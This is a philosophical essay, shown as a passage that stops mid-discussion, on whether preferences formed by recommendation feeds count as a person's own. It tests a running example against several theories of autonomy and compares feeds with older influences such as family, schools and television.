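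People may also endorse a mixture of motives that looks bad when an observer considers each one separately. Ines might say she didn't want any of twenty celebrity videos when asked about them one at a time, but sincerely say she wants half an hour of nonsense after a bad day.

Kleinberg and colleagues allow for this by supposing that moreish content can also be more enjoyable to the reflective self. In Ines's case, let the value of each video be 2 + p instead of 2, with everything else unchanged. Her reflective self then does best at a moreishness of about 0.68, where she watches about 12 videos and the session is worth 14.7, compared with 10 at no moreishness. She would rather have skipped about two of the 12, but she has good reason to accept them because the session as a whole is worth more to her. A platform that maximized the length of her sessions would raise moreishness to about 0.95,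 where she would watch nearly 30 videos and get no net value from the session. So the presence of unwanted videos doesn't show that she would reject the feed, though a large number of them might.

Suppose instead that the person is honest and well informed, isn't objecting to anything, and doesn't endorse the mixture. The gap then shows that she is in conflict, but not which side is her own. The two-selves model can't settle this, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume from the start that the reflective self's preferences are the "actual" ones. Brown, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, also sides with the desires a person reflectively endorses.

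That seems right for the woman who keeps clicking on headlines about what actresses look like now. It is less obvious for a man from a strict family who says that nobody should watch dance videos but enjoys them greatly every night. Perhaps only the pleasure is his own, and he inherited the disapproval from his parents. The lawyer in Brown's story might have told surveys for years that she wanted to practise law. In one version, the thought that she would rather paint occurs to her only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. Saying which motive is the person's own in such cases requires a theory of autonomy, which neither a survey nor a viewing history can supply.

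### When there is no gap

Looking for gaps between what people do and what they say they want also misses cases in which a feed has changed both. In the throat-singing example, Ines's taste had changed so much by the twentieth day that a feed of nothing but singing suited her. If a researcher had asked whether she wanted more of it, she would have said yes, and her answer wouldn't have revealed whether anything was wrong with how she acquired the taste.

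Experiments with displayed ratings and with X's algorithm showed that feeds and recommendations can affect people's answers as well as their clicks. So the slight overall preference for the algorithm's tweets in the Twitter audit is ambiguous. Twitter may have worked out what people wanted, or people may have come to want what it showed them after years of using it.

A feed can also affect second-order desires, and this isn't always bad. Brown imagines Hao, a man who has long known that he is bisexual but has thought little about it during a long marriage. After seeing many posts aimed at LGBTQ+ people, he comes to want to explore that side of himself, and he might well be grateful. He would report no conflict between what he watches and what he wants to want. The same would be true of someone whose feed had gradually led her to admire a diet that was making her ill.

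The gap between what someone watches and what she says she wants may be widest while a feed is still changing her, and may narrow as she comes to approve of what she watches. A platform that surveyed its users every year could then mistake their rising satisfaction for a sign that its recommendations had improved.

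## Do theories of autonomy count feed-formed preferences as a person's own?

Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether a motive is a person's own, and a preference can pass one and fail another. In *Autonomy and Algorithms*, Rydenfelt, Lehtiniemi and colleagues (2025) interviewed editors in chief and technologists about personalized news and concluded that personalization can both enhance and impede the audience's autonomy, depending on what "autonomy" means. The differences are easiest to see if we apply every test to the same person.

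Suppose Ines has used one short-video feed for two years. She has taken up throat singing and practises with a group. She has come to think that street crime is her city's most serious problem, and this now decides her vote. She also scrolls in bed until about one o'clock most nights, though she gets up at half past six. Without the feed's selection of videos, she would have none of these preferences, so all of them are feed-formed. She loves the singing, stands by her concern about crime, and wishes she could put the phone down.

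### Present endorsement

In a 1971 article, Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in caring about which of their desires move them to act. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another video. A second-order volition is a desire to be moved to act by a particular first-order desire. On Frankfurt's view, a person acts freely if she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. He was writing about free will, but philosophers often apply his test to autonomy, as Graff (2025) notes in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*.

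Ines's desire to sing easily passes Frankfurt's test, because she is glad that it gets her out of the house on Saturdays. Her concern about crime passes too, because she wants it to guide her vote, and the test doesn't depend on whether she is right about crime. Her scrolling fails because, when she starts another video at half past midnight, she acts on a desire that she doesn't want to act on. Frankfurt's example of such a person is an unwilling addict, who takes the drug while wanting to act on a different desire.

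Ines might be happy to go on finding the videos tempting as long as she could stop watching at eleven. The philosopher P. S. Greenspan points out about smokers that someone who doesn't want to be moved by an urge may or may not also want to be rid of it. If Ines only wants to be able to stop, a time limit she couldn't override would give her what she wants, even if the feed didn't change.

Suppose instead that Ines comes to like her late nights and wants to have them. She then resembles Frankfurt's willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction. Scanlon explains that this addict acts freely but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is one he wants to act on. He would take the drug even if he disapproved of his addiction. Ines could find out whether she is like him by trying to stop for a week. If she can't, her habit doesn't depend on her approval.

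Under this test, it doesn't matter how the feed produced a desire, only whether the feed's pull now defeats the desires a user wants to be moved by. Brown's argument about frustrated second-order desires relies on this test. The people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment who gave up money to keep time limits on their apps seem to have had this kind of conflict.

A long-standing problem is explaining why a second-order desire should count as the person's own. It may need the endorsement of a third-order desire, which would need the endorsement of a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt first answered that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one desire. The philosopher Gary Watson called this answer arbitrary, and Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* reports that Frankfurt later conceded his notion of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure".

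Another objection, which feeds make more pressing, is that an influence that can produce a desire may also be able to produce the person's approval of it. Graff gives the standard example of a wife whose upbringing taught her to put her husband's wishes before her own, and who does so willingly. Her desires agree at every level, but it seems odd to call her autonomous. Suppose that for a year Ines's feed shows her comedians who mock people with bedtimes, until she is proud of staying up. Her habit would then pass Frankfurt's test, which it used to fail, though she would find it no easier to stop. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, say that theories based only on a person's own attitudes usually count such desires as autonomous.

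### How the preference formed

John Christman thought that a theory of autonomy could avoid these results by looking at a preference's history. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, points out that conditioning could give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires, or even a coherent life, that came entirely from the people who conditioned her. He proposed three conditions, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*. Applied to Ines, they say that she is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

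1. she did not resist its development when she paid attention to how it was developing, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
2. her lack of resistance was not, or would not have been, due to anything that inhibits self-reflection; and
3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Minimal rationality is a fairly weak requirement. Ines's beliefs must not be obviously inconsistent, and her preferences must be transitive, so if she prefers singing to football and football to chess, she must prefer singing to chess. In 1991 Christman left open whether the conditions could apply to beliefs. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele, he said he hoped they would also cover values, character traits and tendencies. They would then apply to the weight Ines gives to crime and her tendency to scroll.

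To apply the test to Ines's singing, imagine that she learns how it began. The feed showed her one singer because people with similar histories had watched him to the end. She watched him too, and the feed showed her hundreds more videos. It is hard to see why she would have resisted this. She may object to the company keeping records of what she watches and still be glad that she sings. It also doesn't matter that she was half asleep for some of the videos, because the test is whether she would have resisted if she had been paying attention and nothing had inhibited her reflection.

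Some people may want a feed to pick their hobbies. Christman argues that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants to form her choices that way. Ines might enjoy being surprised and let the feed choose her entertainment, as other people leave the music to a DJ.

Whether her political concern is autonomous depends on how she would react to its history. Suppose she learns that the feed showed her so many muggings because viewers tend to watch them to the end, not because muggings were common in her city. If she says she would never have let the videos frighten her had she known, her concern fails the first condition. If she says that the muggings happened and she doesn't care why she saw them, her concern meets that condition, even if she is wrong about the crime rate. Cadelo (2024) notes in *The Power of Algorithms to Redefine Human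 Autonomy* that, on Christman's account, false beliefs alone do not remove autonomy. Her concern would fail the third condition if she had read and accepted police figures showing a fall in crime but still insisted that crime was rising.

The habit probably fails Christman's test, because it grew one video at a time while Ines was thinking about something else, and she would have tried to stop it if she had noticed where it was leading, as she is trying now. If she did notice but was too tired to care, it fails the second condition instead. Christman also requires that people be able to reflect on their motives under normal conditions. He adds that if someone needs therapy to do this, therapy is necessary for her autonomy. By the same reasoning, if Ines has no idea how long she scrolls until her phone shows her the total, she needs something like that total to be autonomous about her scrolling.

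Applying this test to a feed means examining how it produced the preference and whether it impaired the user's reflection. Users can seldom trace that history themselves, but the test concerns only what they would do if they could.

It is unclear, however, whether a person's earlier or present resistance counts. Two years ago Ines might have been appalled to learn that she would spend her Saturdays growling in a community hall, but today she is delighted. If the test uses her earlier reaction, hardly any surprising new taste will pass. Using her present reaction means relying on the judgement of someone the feed has helped to form.

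Christman later replaced resistance with alienation. As Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) summarize the newer version in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, a person is autonomous if she is competent and would not feel alienated from her basic values and commitments after sustained critical reflection on them. She is alienated from a value if she finds that it doesn't fit her sense of who she is over time. She must reflect on more than one occasion, in a range of conditions, and consider how she came to have the value. Under this version, a hobby that Ines would once have laughed at can still count as her own. But this version also relies more on her present sense of herself, which the feed may have changed.

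### When the feed has shaped the standards

The Ines whose feed has made her proud of her late nights might learn exactly how it produced both the habit and the pride, think this over with a clear head, and still approve. Nothing would have inhibited her reflection as exhaustion or hypnosis does, but she would be using standards that she got from the feed.

Christman was aware of this danger. He criticizes a similar theory by the philosopher Robert Young because severe conditioning could make people keep identifying with a desire even after learning where it came from. Christman's second condition excludes influences that stop a person from questioning a desire. It is less clear that the condition excludes an influence that leaves her free to question the desire but changes what she counts as a good answer.

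Asking whether a preference fits a person's sense of herself doesn't avoid the problem, because the feed may have shaped that sense too. Bonicalzi and colleagues argue that recommender systems sort people into categories, and that repeated recommendations can make a category more central to how someone sees herself. A person may come to think of herself as a fan of a kind of music that mattered little to her before. If Ines now thinks of herself as a night owl, she won't feel alienated from the habit.

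However, everyone's standards come from somewhere. Ines's older conviction that sensible people are in bed by eleven came from her mother. If an outside origin disqualified a standard, she would have none left to judge with, and nobody would be autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* says that every account of autonomy tries to distinguish influences that undermine autonomy from those that merely play a part in self-government, and it calls the distinction "extremely elusive".

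This problem has a partial solution, because a feed is unlikely to have shaped all of a person's standards. Ines wants to do her job well and to sing in tune on Saturdays, which is hard after five hours' sleep. She can judge her pride in staying up by these other aims. She can also reconsider it after a fortnight without her phone, or talk it over with a sister who has never used the app, which fits Christman's requirement that she reflect in a range of conditions. If the pride fades within the fortnight, it depended on the feed. If it lasts, we have some reason to call it her own, but not a conclusive one, because a standard can outlast whatever produced it. This check works less well for someone who gets most of her ideas from one feed, since she has fewer independent standards.

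Nobody knows how often feeds change people's standards in this way. None of the experiments described so far measured whether a feed had changed what people want to want. Party identification stayed stable in the experiment on X, which suggests that some commitments are hard to shift, but that experiment lasted seven weeks, and Ines has spent two years on her feed.

### Good reasons and long-term plans

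If a feed can alter the standards people use to reflect on their preferences, one response is to judge those preferences by something outside their psychology, as theories of reasons-responsiveness do. In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's version, as Bonicalzi and colleagues describe it, a person acts autonomously if she grasps the relevant reasons for and against what she is doing and controls her action accordingly. This presumably requires her to notice what is going on around her and estimate the advantages and disadvantages of her options. The Ines who is proud of her late nights could fail this test if she is ignoring how they affect her, however sincerely she approves of them.

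Graff applies a theory of this kind to feeds. He distinguishes normative reasons, which are facts that really count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations a person actually acts on. His two conditions for autonomy are:

1. The person must be able, sufficiently often, to act for motivating reasons that are also normative reasons.
2. Her decisions must, sufficiently often, fit her wider commitments, her projects and her plans for her life.

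Both conditions are matters of degree, and both concern the pattern of a person's choices, so one foolish evening does little harm. Graff thinks people can satisfy the first condition but fail the second. He imagines Alice, who has decided to spend some of her free evenings learning French. One evening her feed shows her friend after friend at parties, until she feels her life is dull. It then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two. She has a reason to buy them, since a concert may well be worth going to, but she acts on that reason because of a passing mood, and the concert has nothing to do with her plans. If this happens every week, she will never learn French.

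According to Graff, an influence can exploit a mood by creating it, as the party photographs did with Alice, or by reaching someone who is already in it. To show that the second is possible, he cites an internal document leaked to *The Australian* in 2017, which said that Facebook could work out when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "a failure". Facebook denied using this information to target advertisements.

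Ines's singing satisfies both conditions. She has good reasons to sing, since she enjoys it and it has brought her friends. Her singing may not have satisfied the second condition at the start. If she ordered a Mongolian fiddle at one in the morning after watching six videos, the purchase had little to do with any plan of hers. But Graff, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, holds that commitments create new reasons. After a year of practice, Ines has a reason to turn up on Saturday that she didn't have when she saw the first video.

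Suppose Ines used to attend a Portuguese class and the singing has replaced it. On Graff's account, people may change their plans in response to new experiences, provided they either carry out a decision or knowingly give it up. The change is therefore Ines's own if she decided she would rather sing, but not if she only kept missing the class because she had overslept.

Her concern about crime is harder to judge. After seeing so many videos of muggings, she may believe that muggings in her city have doubled when they have fallen. Graff says that a falsehood can't count in favour of anything, so her vote would not rest on a normative reason. The videos might instead be genuine but unrepresentative. Each would then give her some reason to care about crime, but little help in comparing it with housing or hospitals. A feed with little professional reporting, like X's algorithmic one, may make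 such comparisons harder.

Even an accurate picture of crime could lead Ines away from her own commitments. Graff adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Noggle, in which a man has decided, after long thought, to give his money to nature conservation. An acquaintance who knows this keeps describing starving children to him. The children's hunger is a good reason to give, but the acquaintance is making it harder for the man to act on his decision. If Ines has volunteered for years at a tenants' advice centre and still thinks housing matters most, a feed that frightens her into voting on crime similarly interferes with her acting on that view. But if she has weighed the two issues and changed her mind, her concern about crime is her own.

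The habit fails both conditions. At half past midnight, Ines knows she has an excellent reason to sleep. She often expects the next video to be no good, and her plan to get up and do her job well counts against watching it. The pattern has lasted for months, which is what matters to Graff.

Graff thinks that feeds threaten autonomy in general because companies train them to increase viewing time and clicks. The training ignores whether a video succeeds by giving someone a good reason, and the system has detailed records from which to learn what works on each viewer. This is a sound explanation of how harm could happen, but ignoring reasons is different from working against them. The same training led Ines to something she had good reason to take up. Graff also says that only human moderators, filtering the results afterwards, could bring in a concern for reasons, but the clickbait penalties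 in real ranking formulas already do this crudely. He acknowledges that his examples are mostly illustrative and leaves a thorough review of the evidence to future work. He also suggests that heavy use may weaken the abilities people need to respond to reasons and stick to plans, but he calls the findings on self-esteem somewhat inconclusive.

Critics say this kind of theory confuses being autonomous with being right. If Ines thinks honestly about crime but votes on a false belief, she seems to have governed herself badly rather than not at all. Christman makes the related objection that an external standard of rationality separates autonomy from the judgements real people make. Graff can reply that his first condition requires only an ability that a person exercises often enough. He also leaves open what a normative reason is. On one view, Ines has a reason to do whatever she would want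 to do after deliberating rationally. Her mistake about crime would then count against her autonomy only if deliberation would have corrected it.

But on that view the problem of shaped standards returns, because the woman would deliberate using values the feed had already shaped. Graff could avoid this by holding that some things, such as enough sleep, matter whatever the woman thinks of them. Someone then has to decide which things matter in this way, and may tell a woman who has thought carefully about her late nights that her decision to stay up isn't her own.

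### The conditions she lives in

Rubel and colleagues argue that autonomy depends on a person's circumstances as well as her psychology. They require two kinds of independence. Procedural independence means she understands her situation, reasons reasonably well and has values that are to some degree authentic. They treat authenticity as evidence of autonomy, but not as strictly necessary or sufficient for it. Substantive independence means her social conditions leave her in control of the important parts of her life. She needs attractive alternatives, some financial security, freedom from misinformation that would reduce her control, and the ability to hold unpopular values without suffering for it.

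They take the second requirement from the philosopher Marina Oshana, who describes a woman she calls the "angel of the house". After reflection, this woman chose to be subservient to her husband, and she finds the life gratifying. Oshana says the woman still lacks autonomy, because she has no say in major decisions and has none of the education or connections that would let her leave. Oshana contrasts her with a successful, independent woman who longs for such a marriage but hasn't managed to arrange one. On Oshana's view, the second woman is autonomous even though her life doesn't match her values.

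Ines can be an autonomous person if she has a job, friends and other things to do, and could give up singing without losing much. She might not be autonomous if she earned her living from singing videos, even if she loved singing just as much. A change to the ranking formula could then take away her income overnight, and she would have to sing whatever the feed rewarded.

Whether her political concern is autonomous depends on what else she can find out. If she also reads a newspaper and talks to her neighbours, a feed full of muggings doesn't control what she knows. If the feed is her only source of news and much of it is false, she lacks substantive independence however well she reasons. *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, a later part of the same book (Rubel, Castro and Pham 2021), presents YouTube as an example of a toxic environment that leads people to extreme and conspiratorial videos.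 Its evidence comes largely from journalism about the 2016 American election, and in later experiments Liu and colleagues found that short sessions of slanted recommendations hardly changed people's opinions.

The writer Nir Eyal recommends that designers hook users in four steps: a trigger such as a notification, an action taken in the hope of a reward, the reward itself, which is sometimes good and sometimes dull, and an investment that gives the user a reason to return. Rubel and colleagues argue that such conditioning can make people act in ways that alienate them from their basic values. They describe an Uber driver who gave 94 rides in about three days while chasing the company's "platinum" status. Ines goes through the same four steps when a notification lights up her phone, she scrolls, one video in ten is wonderful, and she follows the person who made it. On Rubel and colleagues'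 account, her scrolling is probably not autonomous.

They note that Duolingo, a language-learning app, uses much the same techniques, and that few people mind because learning a language is valuable to its users. They explain this by distinguishing local autonomy, which concerns particular decisions, from global autonomy, which concerns the course of a person's life. An app that nagged Ines into practising her singing every day might reduce her local autonomy but help her live as she wants. The distinction makes sense, but it can lead us to judge two equally conditioned habits differently because one of them is good for her.

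Oshana's own theory more readily counts Ines's scrolling as autonomous. Oshana holds that people can be alienated from a desire and still be autonomous, as long as they are free to change it. Nobody will punish Ines for deleting the app, so her freedom depends on how much she would lose by deleting it. If all her friends make their plans on the app, she is less free to drop the habit than she seems, like the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment who stayed for fear of missing out.

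This approach can seem to answer a different question from whether Ines's preferences are her own. Oshana says that a monk whose order controls every part of his life lacks autonomy, even if he joined out of his deepest convictions. That may be true, but his faith could still be his own. Similarly, suppose Ines works nights, has little money and can afford no pastime except singing along to free videos. The theory is right that she has too few options. But it would be a mistake to conclude that her love of singing isn't her own, and doing so would dismiss the tastes of people with the fewest choices. Rubel and colleagues partly guard against this by saying that others should respect the actions of people who lack procedural independence.

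### Comparing the verdicts

The table assumes, as at the start, that Ines loves the singing, stands by her concern about crime and wishes she could stop scrolling.

| Theory | Singing | Concern about crime | Nightly scrolling | Facts about the feed that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Her own | Her own | Not her own | Whether its pull defeats the desires she wants to act on |
| Christman | Her own | Her own, unless she would have resisted its development | Probably not her own | How it produced the preference, and whether it impaired her reflection |
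| Graff | Her own | Her own if it rests on good reasons and fits her commitments | Not her own | Whether it gives her good reasons and lets her keep to her plans |
| Rubel and colleagues | Her own, if she doesn't depend on it | Her own if she has other sources of information | Probably not her own | Whether it conditions or misinforms her, and what she would lose by leaving |

Under all four theories, Ines's habit has the weakest claim to being her own, and the hobby she endorses has the strongest. A habit can continue without any judgement that it is worthwhile, and hers continues against her judgement. To keep up the singing, she has to decide to go every Saturday, and she presumably had to get through some weeks of singing badly. The theories disagree most about her political concern, because they differ on whether a badly misinformed person can still be governing herself.

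The agreement in the table about the habit might not hold if the feed made Ines proud of her late nights. Frankfurt's test would then no longer count against the scrolling, and Christman's might not either. Graff could still object if Ines has good reason to sleep, whether or not she thinks so, and Rubel and colleagues could object if conditioning keeps her scrolling. The verdict on the hobby is more secure, but the hobby would fail too if Ines had come to hate singing and kept going only because the app nagged her. On all four theories, the fact that a preference came from a feed doesn't by itself show that it isn't her own.

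## Are feeds worse for autonomy than friends, schools and television?

Ines's mother taught her that sensible people are in bed by eleven, and hardly anyone would ask whether that conviction is really Ines's own. If a cousin had dragged her to a throat-singing concert, nobody would ask it about her singing either. Defenders of feeds can turn such comparisons into an argument for equal treatment, or parity:

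1. Every preference has causes that its holder did not choose.
2. We generally defer to the preferences that family, friends, schools and broadcasters help adults to form.
3. We should treat feed-formed preferences in the same way unless they differ from these in some relevant respect.
4. Nobody has shown such a difference.
5. So we should generally defer to feed-formed preferences.

Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* makes a similar comparison. It argues that influencing people's choices isn't bad in itself, since law channels disputes into courts, schools organize what people learn, and prices steer what they buy.

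The second step has exceptions. Most people are wary of preferences that someone picked up in a cult, or at a school that taught children to inform on their parents. A critic could also reverse the argument and conclude that television undermines autonomy because feeds do and television works in much the same way. The argument therefore doesn't prove that feeds are harmless, but critics who object only to feeds need to name a difference and apply it consistently.

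The difference also has to matter for autonomy. To check this, we can imagine that the feed's influence only benefits Ines. If the difference still gives us a reason to doubt that a preference is hers, it concerns autonomy. If the worry disappears, it was about her welfare. Some differences instead concern how fairly a society distributes power.

### Finding what one would otherwise miss

Feeds may even do more for autonomy than older influences did, because people can't choose what they have never heard of. A television channel with one schedule for a whole country has little room for Mongolian singing, and few schools have a teacher who knows any. To recommend it to Ines, a feed needs some thousands of people with viewing histories like hers, and they can live anywhere.

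*What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar, 2021) is mostly critical, but it accepts that the internet is practically infinite and that people would be lost in it without some means of finding what is relevant to them. *AI-powered recommender systems and the preservation of personal autonomy* (del Valle and Lara, 2023) also describes recommender systems as helping people navigate a growing number of options.

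This benefit concerns autonomy as well as enjoyment. Rubel, Castro and Pham say in *Algorithms and Autonomy* that an effective agent needs an adequate range of options. They also require that people be able to hold unpopular values safely, which is easier when others share them. As Brown's example of Hao suggests, a bisexual man who has never met an openly bisexual person may gain a great deal from a feed that shows him a hundred.

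The experiments support a modest version of this claim. Spotify's personalized suggestions led more people to try podcasts, but each listener played a narrower range of them, and the differences shrank soon after the suggestions stopped. A feed can introduce someone to a new option and then crowd out the others, as in the throat-singing example, where the cooking videos had disappeared by the twentieth day.

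Discovery also supports recommendations in general more than it supports ranking by engagement. MovieLens helps people find films without selling anything, and a good librarian does the same for books. An engagement-optimized feed shows people whatever they will react to, which includes posts that suit minority tastes and rude posts about carbonara. It can also introduce a woman with an eating disorder to people who encourage one another to starve. That is terrible for her, but it doesn't cancel what Ines gained.

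Cosmos Institute argues that recommender systems reduce autonomy even when their suggestions are good. A recommender system predicts what people would choose and arranges their options accordingly, so they pick from a list instead of coming up with possibilities themselves, and they get less practice in deliberating. This is plausible, but its essay offers no evidence for it. Someone who chooses her next novel from a friend's list doesn't come up with the options herself either, but she may still deliberate a good deal about which to read.

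### Does profit taint a preference?

Long before feeds, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that businesses create many of the wants they satisfy. According to Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith*, he held that a person's wants are urgent only if they are "original with himself" and, above all, not created by the production that satisfies them. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith imagines a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, chamber pots or orange squash. He says we should applaud any effort to find the man these goods. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and every purchase made them try harder, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

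Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). In the central passage, reproduced on the blog Austrian Economics and Liberty (2012), Hayek agrees that people would not have most of their wants if left to themselves, but he denies that this makes those wants unimportant. By Galbraith's standard, a cellist's desire to play the cello would not be urgent, since nobody would want to play one if nobody had ever made one.

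Hayek is right that a want can matter, and can be a person's own, even if a producer gave it to her. But Galbraith's conclusion was about how to defend production, and part of it is still right. A company can't justify creating a wish by citing that wish. The dieting videos raised the same problem, but it doesn't settle whether the preference belongs to the user.

A preference can plausibly be a person's own even if someone encouraged it for profit. Suppose a woman's aunt taught her to knit because the aunt owned a wool shop and wanted another customer. Twenty years later, the niece knits every evening and gives away the jumpers. Learning the motive might change her opinion of her aunt, but it would be odd to conclude that her love of knitting isn't hers. The profit motive also distinguishes feeds from most parents and friends, but not from commercial television, which sold its viewers' attention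 to advertisers for decades.

Two examples from Rubel and colleagues suggest that profit isn't what matters. Duolingo and Uber both want to make money, and they use much the same methods. Duolingo has told lapsed learners that its mascot, a bird, will eat a poisoned loaf if they don't return. Yet Rubel and colleagues find Duolingo's methods fairly innocuous and object to Uber's rewards for drivers, because they judge each by its effect on people's lives as a whole. A ministry or a church could also run TikTok's ranking formula without making money, and the tastes it produced would be no more the users' own than those TikTok produces.

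Profit helps predict where a feed will diverge from its users' interests. Benn and Lazar say that automated influence typically aims both to benefit users and to make money from them. YouTube at first optimized its recommendations for clicks, which encouraged people to post videos with enticing titles and little else. In 2012, it gave more weight to viewing time, which was closer in one way to what viewers wanted. YouTube expected viewers to be more satisfied and to see more advertisements, and viewing time grew by 50% a year for three years. But Rubel and colleagues argue that the change also favoured conspiracy theorists, who are good at keeping people watching. In that respect, the new goal may have been further from what viewers wanted.

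The conflict is clearest when a user would be better off stopping, because the company loses money if it helps her stop. For someone who doesn't mind staying up, this is a problem of welfare. It is also a problem of autonomy for Ines, who wants to sleep, because the feed helps keep her up against her wish, whatever the company's reasons.

A motive can also matter to autonomy if the person cares about it. If a friend recommends a restaurant and Ines learns that the owner paid him, she will trust the recommendation less. Christman's test of resistance allows for this, since some people would resist any taste that a company had encouraged to sell advertisements, while others would not mind. So the company's motive may make feed-formed preferences non-autonomous for some people but not for others.

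### Shaping millions of people at once

YouTube says that recommendations produce almost three-quarters of viewing time on the site, a figure Rubel and colleagues cite. Cosmos Institute estimates that algorithms steer about a fifth of people's waking lives. It assumes that people spend five hours a day on social media, video and music, and that recommendations guide about two-thirds of that time. The estimate is rough, but few friends or teachers take up that much of a person's time.

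The number of people who use a feed, as distinct from how much of Ines's time it takes, doesn't make her love of singing any less her own. Her motives and their history would be the same if she were the only person who had come to love singing through the feed. National curricula and television also shaped millions of people, and unlike personalized feeds, they gave them much the same material.

Benn and Lazar distinguish interactional objections to automated influence from structural ones. An interactional objection is that an influence wrongs a particular person, who can complain on her own behalf. Structural objections concern the combined results of many such influences, including who ends up with power and effects that are tiny for each person but large in total. They argue that the structural objections are stronger, and that the main question is whether anyone has legitimate authority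 to exercise this influence.

A company can have power over the public without making individual voters' opinions any less their own. Suppose, as an invented example, that a change to a feed's ranking formula changes the vote of one person in 200 in a country with 40 million voters. Most voters have no grounds for complaint, and those who changed their minds may have done so for good reasons. But the company has changed 200,000 votes, and voters neither chose the people responsible nor can remove them, whereas they can replace the politicians who set a school curriculum. This difference in accountability is serious, but it concerns fairness and power rather than each voter's autonomy.

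Such power can be objectionable even if nobody abuses it. Rubel and colleagues give the example of Mikhail Khodorkovsky, whose company controlled a sizeable share of Russia's oil. He could do almost anything he liked as long as he stayed in the government's favour, but when he came into conflict with it, he was imprisoned for nearly a decade. People who depend on a feed for news or customers are in a similar but much milder position, since its owner can change the formula at any time. Rubel and colleagues treat both autonomy and security against arbitrary power as parts of freedom, so they can say that a person's preferences are her own but that she is not fully free.

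Scale may affect individual autonomy indirectly. If everyone Ines knows has a feed from the same company, she has fewer independent opinions to test her own against. Her colleagues may worry about crime because they have seen similar videos, and she may take their agreement as confirmation. But television could have the same effect, probably more strongly when a whole country watched the same few programmes. Personalized recommendations made Spotify's listeners differ more from one another, so feeds might even be better than television in this respect.

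### Adapting to one person

A television producer can't see when Ines loses interest. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, contrast older advertisements, which sat in magazines and beside roads until people came across them, with digital platforms that adapt to each person and keep learning from how that person responds. In effect, each video in a feed also tests what holds Ines's attention. If she keeps watching after a frightening one at midnight, the system may show her more of them at that hour.

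Friends and parents also adapt to the person they are trying to influence. A mother may know that a certain sigh will get her son to come home for Christmas. But Graff points out that software can detect moods from signs most people would miss, such as cursor movements. Graff adds that software plays on feelings whenever doing so improves its score, whereas a decent friend does so only for the sake of something he thinks important. We could add that Ines and her friends learn each other's tricks about equally quickly, and that friends eventually get tired and stop.

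Adaptation can't be bad for autonomy in itself, because a feed could hardly have led Ines to singing without adapting to her. Benn and Lazar distinguish matching people with things they may like from tailoring a message to whatever persuades them. They say that experiments show tailoring can work, but that there is little public information about how widely companies use it. A feed mostly matches people with videos that others have made. It could still match videos to people's weaknesses, for example if it learned to choose the crime report whose music and editing unsettle Ines most.

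In *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, White (2024) disputes the "control argument", which holds that apps capture attention automatically, that users can't prevent this, and that they therefore lose control of their attention. But recent psychology has moved away from strictly dividing attention that people direct from attention that bright or noisy things capture. Mood, motivation and past rewards all influence where people look.

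White also argues that targeted advertising is much less effective than its sellers suggest. In a 2009 study, about 8% of users accounted for 85% of ad clicks. Another study, published in 2013 and covering over a million customers, found that online advertising barely influenced those between 20 and 40, if at all.

These findings count against the idea that users are helpless, but critics of feeds don't need to claim that they are. If past rewards direct attention, a feed that supplies dozens of small rewards every night could gradually train users' attention. Advertisements are also a harder test of influence than videos, because getting people to spend money is harder than keeping them watching. The time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment suggest that the temptation is strong but people can resist it with some help.

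No experiment described so far shows that personal adaptation makes a feed harder to resist. People may keep watching simply because the videos are good and never run out. Researchers could test this by asking people in advance when they want to stop. Half would then get a feed that adapts to them as they watch, and the rest would each get the sequence of videos a feed had chosen for someone with very similar tastes. Both groups would see videos that suited them, but only the first group's feed would respond to their moods. If the first group overran their chosen stopping times by more, adaptation would be part of the reason.

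Such a result would mean that feeds are better than television at getting people to act on desires they don't want to act on, which would be a relevant difference. It would be a reason to doubt that Ines's scrolling is autonomous, but not a reason to doubt that her singing is.

### Is it manipulation?

Many critics would say that a feed, unlike a teacher or a friend, manipulates people. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Susser and colleagues define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting her vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. This makes manipulation different from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and coercion, which openly removes options.

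On this account, manipulation threatens people's autonomy even when it benefits them. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who has struggled all his life with a bad habit and wakes one morning to find it gone. He would be happy, but perhaps also confused and suspicious, because he wouldn't understand his own behaviour. A feed could have a similar effect. Ines knows that her videos are personalized, but not that the system has learned to hold her attention with frightening ones. Susser and colleagues acknowledge that some familiar influences are covert too, and they think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers. In such cases they would question the second step of the parity argument as well as the claim that feeds are no different.

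Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that manipulation needn't be hidden. He describes Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has never planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them, but she begins to have doubts about not having children. Marianne, a moderate Republican, knows that radicals on Twitter want to provoke her and believes that the algorithm favours such posts, but she still feels more resentful after reading them.

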